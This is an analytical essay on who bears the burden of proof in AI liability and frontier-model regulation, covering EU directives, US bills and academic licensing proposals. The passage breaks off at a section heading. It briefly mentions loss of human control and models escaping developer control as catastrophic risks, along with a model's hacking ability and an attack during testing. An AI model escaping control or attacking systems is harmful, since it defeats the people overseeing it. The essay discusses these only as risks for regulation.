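Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers, including software developers, must pay for damage caused by a product that was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. A contract cannot exclude this liability. The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

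Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. A job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm has no claim, and neither does a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into.

### Getting the developer's records

Suppose a diabetic woman uses an AI app that suggests insulin doses and ends up in hospital after an overdose. The developer holds the test results and the logs. To obtain them under Article 9, she must first sue and present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the suggested dose and a medical report. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential.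 The developer can use the same article to demand her evidence, such as her blood sugar readings.

The court can also require the developer to present its evidence in an understandable form, since a patient could make little use of a million lines of raw logs. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, this may mean compiling and sorting the material rather than handing it over as is. The Belgian government has acknowledged that the duty goes further than the country's existing rules on producing documents.

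If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a developer that never kept logs has none to disclose. The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and a court can also presume a defect when a developer breaks a mandatory safety rule. However, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU legislators had delayed a core part of the Act.

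### When a court must presume a defect or a causal link

Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then lists five situations in which the court presumes part of this:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | Defect |
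| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

If the app told the patient to inject 80 units instead of 8, she can rely on an obvious malfunction. If it suggested 11, the error is less obvious, and she probably needs the last rule in the table.

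The rule on excessive difficulty is the most important one for AI. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, a court can find excessive difficulty without the claimant having to explain an AI system's particular characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. She must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, so she cannot win just because the technology is complicated.

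How much the presumption helps claimants depends on their country's ordinary standard of proof. German courts normally require a judge to be convinced that a fact is true, whereas Irish courts accept a probability above 50%. If "likely" in the directive means more likely than not, a German patient whose claim is 60% likely to be true would lose under the ordinary rule but win under the directive, unless the developer rebuts the presumption. An Irish patient with the same claim would win under the ordinary rule.

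The presumption can also favour a claimant whose case as a whole is weak. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the app was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the overdose. The chance of both is 36%, but a court could presume both because each is likely. The same problem arises in ordinary trials when courts assess each part of a claim separately.

### How the developer answers

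The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. It could rerun the same version of the app with the patient's data and show that the app suggests a safe dose, or show that she injected more than the app suggested. Article 10 does not specify how convincing this evidence must be, so national courts will have to decide.

Evidence from one case may also help later claimants. The Court of Justice held in 2015, under the 1985 directive, that if pacemakers in a production series may be faulty, a court can treat all of them as defective without examining each one. Copies of a software version are more alike than pacemakers, so a defect that one patient proves could be hard to deny in the next case.

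Even after a court finds a defect and a causal link, the developer can escape liability by proving one of several defences. The development risk defence is probably the most useful for AI. The developer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, not just that the developer was unaware of it. The test covers the whole period in which the developer controlled the product, so a weakness that researchers discover a year after release can defeat the defence if the developer could still have updated the product. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not allow this defence.

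Manufacturers can normally also argue that the defect appeared only after they sold the product. A developer cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update it controlled or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

### Which countries have acted

All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. By August, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

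Germany's parliament then passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

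These delays matter to victims because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. A Spanish patient cannot rely on Article 10 against a developer until Spain passes a law implementing it, although she may have a claim against the Spanish state for the delay.

National laws may also differ in substance. The directive generally forbids member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Denmark plans to keep its own rule that once the claimant has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link, distributors must prove that they did not make the product dangerous.

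Evidence of the new rules' effects will take time to emerge. Products already on the market stay under the old law, so courts may first have to decide when an updated model counts as a new product. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effect on apps and online services to become clear only with the first judgments.

### The AI Liability Directive

The EU originally planned a second law for the cases that product liability leaves out. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have applied to claims based on fault, for any type of damage and any victim, including companies. Claimants could have used it against businesses that use AI systems as well as those that develop them.

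The proposal dealt with a particular gap in the evidence. Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool without checking its training data as the AI Act requires, and the tool gives a qualified applicant a low score. To win damages, she has to connect three things:

1. The company was at fault because it did not check the data.
2. That fault led to the low score.
3. The low score led to her rejection.

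The applicant would still have had to prove the first and third points, although a court could have presumed fault if the company disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. The court would have presumed the second point if the circumstances made it likely. The company could have rebutted that presumption by, for example, retraining the tool on corrected data and showing that her score stayed the same.

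For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the company showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. People harmed by high-risk systems could also have asked for evidence before suing, to find out whom to sue. The Product Liability Directive requires disclosure only once a case is under way.

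In support of the proposal, the European Commission argued that victims might give up because proving fault in an opaque system was too expensive, and that businesses faced 27 national liability regimes that courts might adapt unpredictably. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle. The Commission estimated that common rules would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the European AI market in 2025, a forecast that deserves some caution because the Commission was also proposing the law.

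Businesses opposed a complete reversal of the burden of proof, and most of those consulted considered strict liability disproportionate. Easing the burden had more support, particularly among smaller firms. The Commission therefore chose rebuttable presumptions as the least intrusive option and wrote that the proposal did not reverse the burden of proof. However, the company would still have lost on a presumed point if the evidence was inconclusive.

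Others thought the proposal was too weak. The Commission had published it two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Noto La Diega and Bezerra argued that making fault easier to prove was not enough when language models behave unpredictably and people hand complex tasks to autonomous agents.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the decision, saying that national governments' "big reluctance" had left no prospect of an agreement (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Stanciuc instead describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations are probably right, since a Commission looking for laws to cut would naturally start with one that governments did not want.

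Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the directive back. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that fines under that Act punish companies without compensating victims. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replies that Europe already has a full set of rules and is falling behind American and Chinese developers. The Product Liability Directive only partly resolves Benifei's objection. It helps the insulin patient, but the rejected applicant still has to prove under national law that the company was at fault and that this fault affected her score.

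### Hacked data and presumed fault

The EU already presumes fault in its data protection law, the GDPR. Under Article 82, a company or public body that controls personal data must compensate people for damage caused by a breach of the law, unless it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

In 2019, hackers stole data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it online. A woman sued the agency because she feared criminals would misuse her data. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the agency had to prove its security was adequate, although the theft alone did not prove it was inadequate. The agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack. This rule suits cyberattacks well, because an outsider can rarely find out how an organization protected its systems.

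The court has kept the exemption narrow. In April 2024, in a case against the German legal database juris, it held that a company cannot excuse itself by showing that an employee ignored its instructions. An AI developer might similarly argue that its agent did not follow instructions, but the court has not decided such a case.

Claimants must still prove damage. In 2023 the court held that a breach of the GDPR does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation, although even minor damage can qualify. In the Bulgarian case it accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage, but national courts must check that the fear is well founded. In a German case, staff at an electronics shop gave a customer's documents to another customer by mistake and recovered them within half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough for compensation.

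Damages can also be too small to influence a company's behaviour. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for a Facebook user who had lost control of his data. If a breach affected six million people and one in a thousand sued and won that amount, the company would pay €600,000 in total, which may well be less than better security would have cost.

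### Chinese courts and polluters

China reversed the burden of proof on causation in pollution cases more than twenty years ago. Under a rule now in its Civil Code, a polluter must prove that its conduct did not cause the claimant's harm. The claimant also does not have to prove that the polluter was careless.

In one well-known case, 1,721 residents of Pingnan county in Fujian sued a chemical plant over damage to crops and trees, asking for more than 10 million yuan in total. The plant could not prove that its emissions were harmless, and in 2005 the provincial high court ordered it to stop polluting and pay about 684,000 yuan, roughly 400 yuan per claimant. Reversing the burden of proof helped the residents on causation, but they still had to prove how much they had lost.

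The legal scholar Lü Zhongmei and colleagues examined about a thousand Chinese environmental judgments in a 2011 study and found that courts had applied the rule reversing the burden of proof in only about half of the pollution damages cases. Judges often preferred an expert report on causation, and claimants who had to pay for that report still carried much of the burden in practice.

In 2015 the Supreme People's Court required claimants to offer some evidence of a connection between the pollution and the damage. The polluter could then rebut causation by showing, for example, that its pollutant could not cause such damage, never reached the place, or arrived after the damage occurred. The claimant's initial burden is close to the European requirement that a causal link be likely. It filters out baseless claims, but it also lets a reluctant judge put most of the burden back on the victim.

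The share of cases that claimants win would be a poor measure of the effect of reversing the burden of proof. Suppose 100 people sue under the ordinary rule and 60 win. If a reversal raises the number who sue to 200 and 100 of them win, the success rate falls from 60% to 50%, although 40 more people receive compensation.

### Why China gave up the rule for hospitals

From April 2002, Chinese hospitals sued by patients had to prove both that they had not been at fault and that the treatment had not caused the harm. Hospitals bore this burden for the usual reason that they had the medical records and the expertise. They often met it with a report from a panel of other doctors organised by the local medical association. Patients distrusted these panels, and some protested at hospitals instead of going to court.

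Doctors complained that the rule forced them into defensive medicine, such as ordering tests or avoiding risky treatments to protect themselves from lawsuits. Defensive medicine can make patients pay for unnecessary scans, and very sick patients may be turned away, but the evidence that the rule caused it is weak. Much of that evidence comes from doctors describing their own behaviour, and Chinese hospitals in those years already had a financial reason to order too many tests and drugs because these provided much of their income. In a study published in 2014, Alex He found that defensive medicine was still common among doctors in Shenzhen several years after the rule had ended.

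The legislature nevertheless accepted the doctors' argument, and a new tort law restored the ordinary burden in July 2010. It kept a presumption of fault for hospitals that break medical rules, hide or refuse to hand over records, or forge or destroy them. These triggers resemble the first two in the European directive. They also give a hospital less reason to order unnecessary scans, because it can avoid the presumption by following the rules and keeping honest records.

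### Presuming that an AI system malfunctions

Hiller and Sewell's American proposal would let courts presume a malfunction in many more cases, because it requires only that the system be opaque and have a consequential use. They apply the idea mainly to disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason.

A rejected applicant who brings a disparate impact claim normally has to identify the practice and show the disparity. If an employer's software accepts 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, Black applicants are accepted at two-thirds the rate of white applicants, a gap American regulators have traditionally treated as a warning sign. But the applicant sees only her own rejection. Under Hiller and Sewell's proposal, the presumed malfunction would lead to a second rebuttable presumption,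 that the system has a disparate impact.

The proposal gives developers a reason to build systems they can explain. But opacity is poor evidence of discrimination, so developers of fair systems would have to defend themselves as often as developers of biased ones. They would also have to rebut the presumption by explaining their system. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a decision, so a court that insisted on a full explanation would make the presumption impossible to rebut. Acceptance rates for each group would be better evidence, and the employer or vendor can usually produce them.

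### Presumptions that favour compliant developers

Some laws instead presume that a developer behaved properly if it followed certain rules. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If a developer met the Act's specific duties, such as giving its customers documentation and reporting discrimination it discovered, courts would presume that it had taken reasonable care. The state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, would then have to prove otherwise.

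The Act also gave developers a separate defence if they found and corrected a violation through their own testing and followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers had to prove this defence. After businesses objected, legislators postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and opponents continued to press for a narrower law.

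The case for such a presumption is that "reasonable care" is vague, particularly for a small company that cannot predict what a court will expect. With a list of duties, the company knows what to do, and the presumption rewards it for keeping records that a court or regulator may later need. The risk is that developers do only what is on the list. Suppose an extra safeguard would cost $2 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm, but isn't on the list. A developer that already qualifies for the presumption has little financial reason to add the safeguard.

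A presumption of this kind can also be hard to rebut. In Texas, courts presume that a drug maker is not liable for inadequate warnings if the FDA approved them. Texas law lets a patient rebut this by proving that the company withheld important information from the FDA, but in 2012 the Fifth Circuit held that federal law prevents this unless the FDA itself has found that the company deceived it. If the FDA never investigates, even a patient with good evidence of deception can't use it to rebut the presumption.

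## Laws and bills that put the burden on frontier AI developers

The presumptions in damages claims apply only after someone has been harmed. For dangerous capabilities, many legislators want rules that apply before a frontier developer releases a model or soon afterwards. The European Union has passed such a law. The United States relies on a voluntary review, though members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules. Legal scholars have been designing approval systems for algorithms since the 2010s.

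A hypothetical hard case helps to compare these laws and bills. A developer has trained a new model, and after months of testing, experts still disagree about whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Neither the developer nor the government can prove its case, so whether the model goes on sale depends on who has the burden of proof.

### Europe's presumption about computing power

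The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. Article 51 presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 3.6 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

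Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the model keeps its classification, so the provider bears the burden of persuasion. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users, but then the Commission has to justify the classification.

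This trigger is easy to check because developers know roughly how much computing power they used, but it is less reliable as evidence of capability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which have improved a great deal since legislators chose the threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was among the largest in 2023 but would be unremarkable in 2026, so its provider might have a good argument for an exemption. The threshold may also miss a small model trained on a larger one's output, even if it keeps many of the larger model's abilities. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

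A provider that fails to rebut the presumption can still sell its model, but it has to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that the model is capable enough to need these precautions, which is much weaker than presuming that it is unsafe.

### What the Code of Practice asks a provider to justify

In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had drafted to explain how providers can meet these duties. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, so it still carries a burden of production.

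Signatories must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider defines in advance the level it would accept, usually in terms of what the model can do. It adds a safety margin to allow for errors in its tests and for improvements in how people use the model after release. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

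The provider explains this decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In it, the provider must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and identify conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider might argue that its model cannot guide an amateur through growing a virus, but that this would change if someone connected the model to laboratory robots.

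When experts cannot agree on how dangerous a model is, the code seems to require the provider to hold it back, because no one has shown that the risk is acceptable. But the provider sets the acceptable level of risk, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. It must send in its report, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree. A provider that judges the risk acceptable despite the disagreement can therefore release the model, and the AI Office has to challenge the decision afterwards.

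The code has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The provider has to show three things about each risk:

1. The new model creates no materially different ways for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. The provider knows of no other change, such as weaker safeguards, that would increase the risk.

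The provider can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code normally requires. This saves repeated work on small updates, but it resembles the 510(k) route for American medical devices, which relies on "substantial equivalence" to an older device. The older model can be one that went on sale before the code existed and so was never assessed under it. The benchmark condition is stricter than substantial equivalence because small increases in danger should raise the scores, but it works only if the benchmarks measure the relevant danger.

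The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before ordering a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from its own evaluation, so it carries much of the burden of proof at that stage. EU legislators have delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

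### Voluntary review in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gives the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before release. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, and the final order expressly rejects mandatory licensing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. Formally, then, a developer can release its model after 30 days even if the reviewers have doubts.

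In practice the government may have more control than that. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. This implies developers already wait for the government's consent, which would not be surprising for companies that want federal contracts. An informal veto can delay a model as long as a formal one, but the developer may not know what standard it has to meet and may have no official decision to appeal.

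The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before the standards are set. The audits should produce evidence that the government would otherwise lack, but an auditor's doubts would not by themselves keep a model off the market.

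### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff argued in September that Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said only legislation could make every company accept them. He announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

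Of the main bills in Congress, MONITOR is the most similar to drug approval. A developer could not release an advanced model until a new regulator in the Commerce Department approved it. Private bodies called independent verification organizations would assess the developer's models and practices. If the regulator required evidence of safety and experts remained divided on whether the model was safe, it would stay off the market.

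The history of drug law suggests that a bill's deadlines matter as much as its standard of proof. If models were approved automatically after a deadline, as drugs were under the 1938 law, an overworked regulator could approve them by accident. Without a deadline, the regulator could delay a safe model indefinitely without having to explain why.

### Government tests under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act would also make developers liable for some unintended harm.

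Representative Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, said that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But under the draft, the government would produce much of the evidence itself, so it would share the burden of production with the developer. The developer would still lose if its model could not meet the standards.

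Government testing makes it harder for developers to choose tests that their models are likely to pass. In most industries it would be wasteful for the government to test every product, but very few companies train frontier models, so the cost should be manageable. Finding enough evaluators who understand the models as well as their developers do may be harder than paying for the tests.

The draft covers internal use because a model can cause harm before it goes on sale, as in the attack on Hugging Face. But a rule requiring tests before internal use might not have prevented that attack, because it happened during a test. The government would also need rules on how to isolate models during testing.

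The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This power matters because a regulator that reviews each model separately may fall behind if AI systems start designing their successors.

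The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the law passed, but most of the law's other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until the middle of 2028. This delay is the draft's most serious practical weakness, because developers release new models every few months.

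### Who has to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, but most of the stricter duties apply only to the largest companies. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as a model escaping its developer's control or giving help with a biological weapon when the public could not get that help elsewhere.

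According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organization to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. Risk is acceptable under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which is the release threshold p < B / (B + L) in words.

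If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An unfavourable assessment would not by itself stop a release. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. A company that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million a day.

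The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas in drug approval the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. If experts disagreed about whether the model was dangerous at all, the Secretary would struggle to show an imminent catastrophe, and the model would probably stay on sale. A provisional order could keep it off the market for a few weeks while the verifier looked for better evidence.

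The July text thus separates the two burdens. Developers have to open their records, which addresses outsiders' lack of evidence, but the government loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The Foundation for American Innovation defends this arrangement. It argues that licensed verifiers can keep up with changing practices better than technical standards written into law, and that the Commerce Department should intervene only when a risk is imminent. Waiting until a risk is imminent is reasonable for risks that give some warning, but it works poorly for a model whose first serious misuse is a catastrophe, because nobody may be able to show that the risk is imminent in time to prevent it.

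Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. It still sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but the revised version would not override stronger state laws, and neither would MONITOR or SAFE. As recently as September, senators were negotiating a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

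None of these bills is law and, like the TRAIN Act, they will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The draft uses the same thresholds as FRONTIER, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. It also requires outside evaluators to assess developers.

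FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in how the government can stop a model. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary can issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court. The court would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

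Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected the main criticisms. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a model on sale. If blocking a model would cost its developer and users $200 million, but releasing it carried a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster, the expected harm from release would be $500 million. The court should then block the model, but it might not if it focused on the costs the draft lists. A judge would presumably still give some weight to the danger, since the department's whole case would be about it.

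Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI. It also would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. If the rules proved too weak, Congress would have to pass another law. Calvin thinks the draft could make it harder for a court to block a model than it is now.

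The best argument for the draft is that officials could abuse a power to block models, for example to punish a company for political reasons. A 45-day suspension at the wrong moment could make a developer lose its lead over competitors. A judge who doesn't have to defer to the government is a safeguard against such abuse. Hashim suggests that this fear explains the draft, because the executive branch has already targeted Anthropic. He also says the draft has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be revised.

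A court order protects companies from the government better than FRONTIER's hearing does, but it gives the public less protection from a dangerous model. Under FRONTIER's procedure, a developer can lose several weeks of sales because of a government mistake. Anthropic's draft requires a court order, so a dangerous model can stay on sale until the court rules. Federal courts can act within days in an emergency, but probably not when the evidence is technical and the experts disagree.

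The table compares the instruments, including how each would treat the model in the hard case.

| Instrument | Trigger | Starting presumption | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Training above 10^25 operations | The model has high-impact capabilities | The provider must justify its decision to release | Provider should hold the model back, but makes the decision itself |
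| Present US review | A new frontier model | None | The developer gives access voluntarily | Model goes on sale, at least on paper |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | No release without approval | The developer must obtain approval | Model probably stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Release or internal use | No use before government tests | The model must meet government standards | Depends on the standards |
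| FRONTIER Act, July text | An imminent catastrophic risk | The model may stay on sale | The Secretary must justify an order | Model stays on sale, perhaps after a short suspension |
| Anthropic's draft | A government petition to a court | The model may stay on sale | The Commerce Department must persuade the court | Model stays on sale |

### Tutt and Scherer: approve or certify

Andrew Tutt proposed an approval regime in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He compared complex algorithms to drugs, because even experts may be unable to predict their effects or explain why something went wrong. A federal agency would sort algorithms by how predictable they are, on a suggested scale from fully predictable programs to systems that can improve themselves.

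Most algorithms would face light rules or none. Companies would have to prove in trials that the most complex or dangerous ones were safe and worked before selling them. The agency could also restrict an approved algorithm to particular uses. This approach is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. A drug company can test a pill on patients with one disease, but no trial covers everything that someone might ask a model to do.

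Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposes letting developers choose whether to seek certification. An agency would certify AI systems whose developers had tested them and submitted the results. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability. In the hard case, the agency would presumably refuse certification, but the developer could still release the model and accept the greater liability.

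Scherer's design gives developers a good reason to apply for certification when the risks are ordinary. If a developer expects to pay $30 million in damages under strict liability but only $5 million under negligence, it will seek certification as long as this costs less than $25 million. The incentive largely disappears for disasters far larger than the company's assets, because it could not pay the damages under either rule. The design is therefore weakest for models that could cause such disasters, which are the models legislators worry about most.

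### Unlawful until justified

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue for "unlawfulness by default" in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). Under their proposal, a high-risk AI system would be illegal until its developer showed that it was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purpose and legal basis were legitimate.

European data protection law already puts some of the burden of proof on companies. A company may not process personal data unless it has one of the legal grounds listed in the GDPR, and it must be able to show that it complies. Malgieri and Pasquale would extend this approach from the data to the whole AI system.

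Their proposal covers harms that an approval regime focused on disasters would miss. For example, a recruitment tool could be unlawful because it was biased, even if it never endangered anyone's life. But a developer would have to prove that its system lacked several faults, some of them vaguely defined. Accuracy can be measured against a target, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, and a developer cannot collect evidence of fairness until it knows which definition the regulator will use. The proposal would also need an additional test for dangerous capabilities, because a model could be accurate, unbiased and honest and still explain how to make a virus.

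### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes reversing the burden of proof for large-scale risks. Regulators would list the main dangers and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. A company that wanted to develop or deploy a high-risk system would have to show that its activities kept every risk below its limit. If it could not, it would have to stop or add safeguards.

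The company would provide technical evidence about the model, including how it behaves in tests, what researchers can learn from its internal workings, and how it was trained. It would also provide operational evidence about itself, including its protection against theft, its safety culture and its emergency plans. A regulator could accept a model with strong safeguards from a company that had shown it could keep them working, but refuse the same model from a company whose employees routinely ignored safety rules.

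The European code lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk, and under FRONTIER's July text, risks are weighed against benefits. Wasil and colleagues would instead make the regulator publicly set a numerical limit on risk. This would prevent a developer from lowering the standard when a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. It would also expose the regulator to criticism from both sides, since any limit above zero accepts some chance of mass death, and a very low one may be impossible to meet.

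Suppose the regulator allowed at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model would contribute to an epidemic. If the developer could show only that the chance was below 1 in 100, the model would not qualify, even if the true chance were 1 in 1,000,000.

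## Can developers prove that a model is safe enough to release?

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then said the administration was considering an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June made testing voluntary, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

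Requiring proof of safety presumes that a frontier model is dangerous. That presumption makes sense only if the possible harm is grave and hard to undo, developers can produce informative evidence, refusing release would prevent the harm, and the delay does less harm than it prevents.

### Grave harm and small probabilities

The first premise is strongest for biological weapons. A contagious virus would keep spreading even after the developer withdrew its model, and anyone who already had the instructions would still have them. By contrast, victims of a cyberattack can often restore their systems from backups, and defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers do. The difference is one of degree, because an attack on hospitals or power grids could still kill people.

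The model must also make the harm more likely. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppose 20 people a year try to make a dangerous virus, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and a success does $1 trillion of damage. A model that raised each person's chance by 40% would add

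20 × 0.0004 × $1 trillion = $8 billion

of expected harm a year. A model that gave them no useful help would add nothing, however terrible the virus. The developer therefore has to produce evidence about a small change in a small probability.

### Is the capability absent, or do safeguards contain it?

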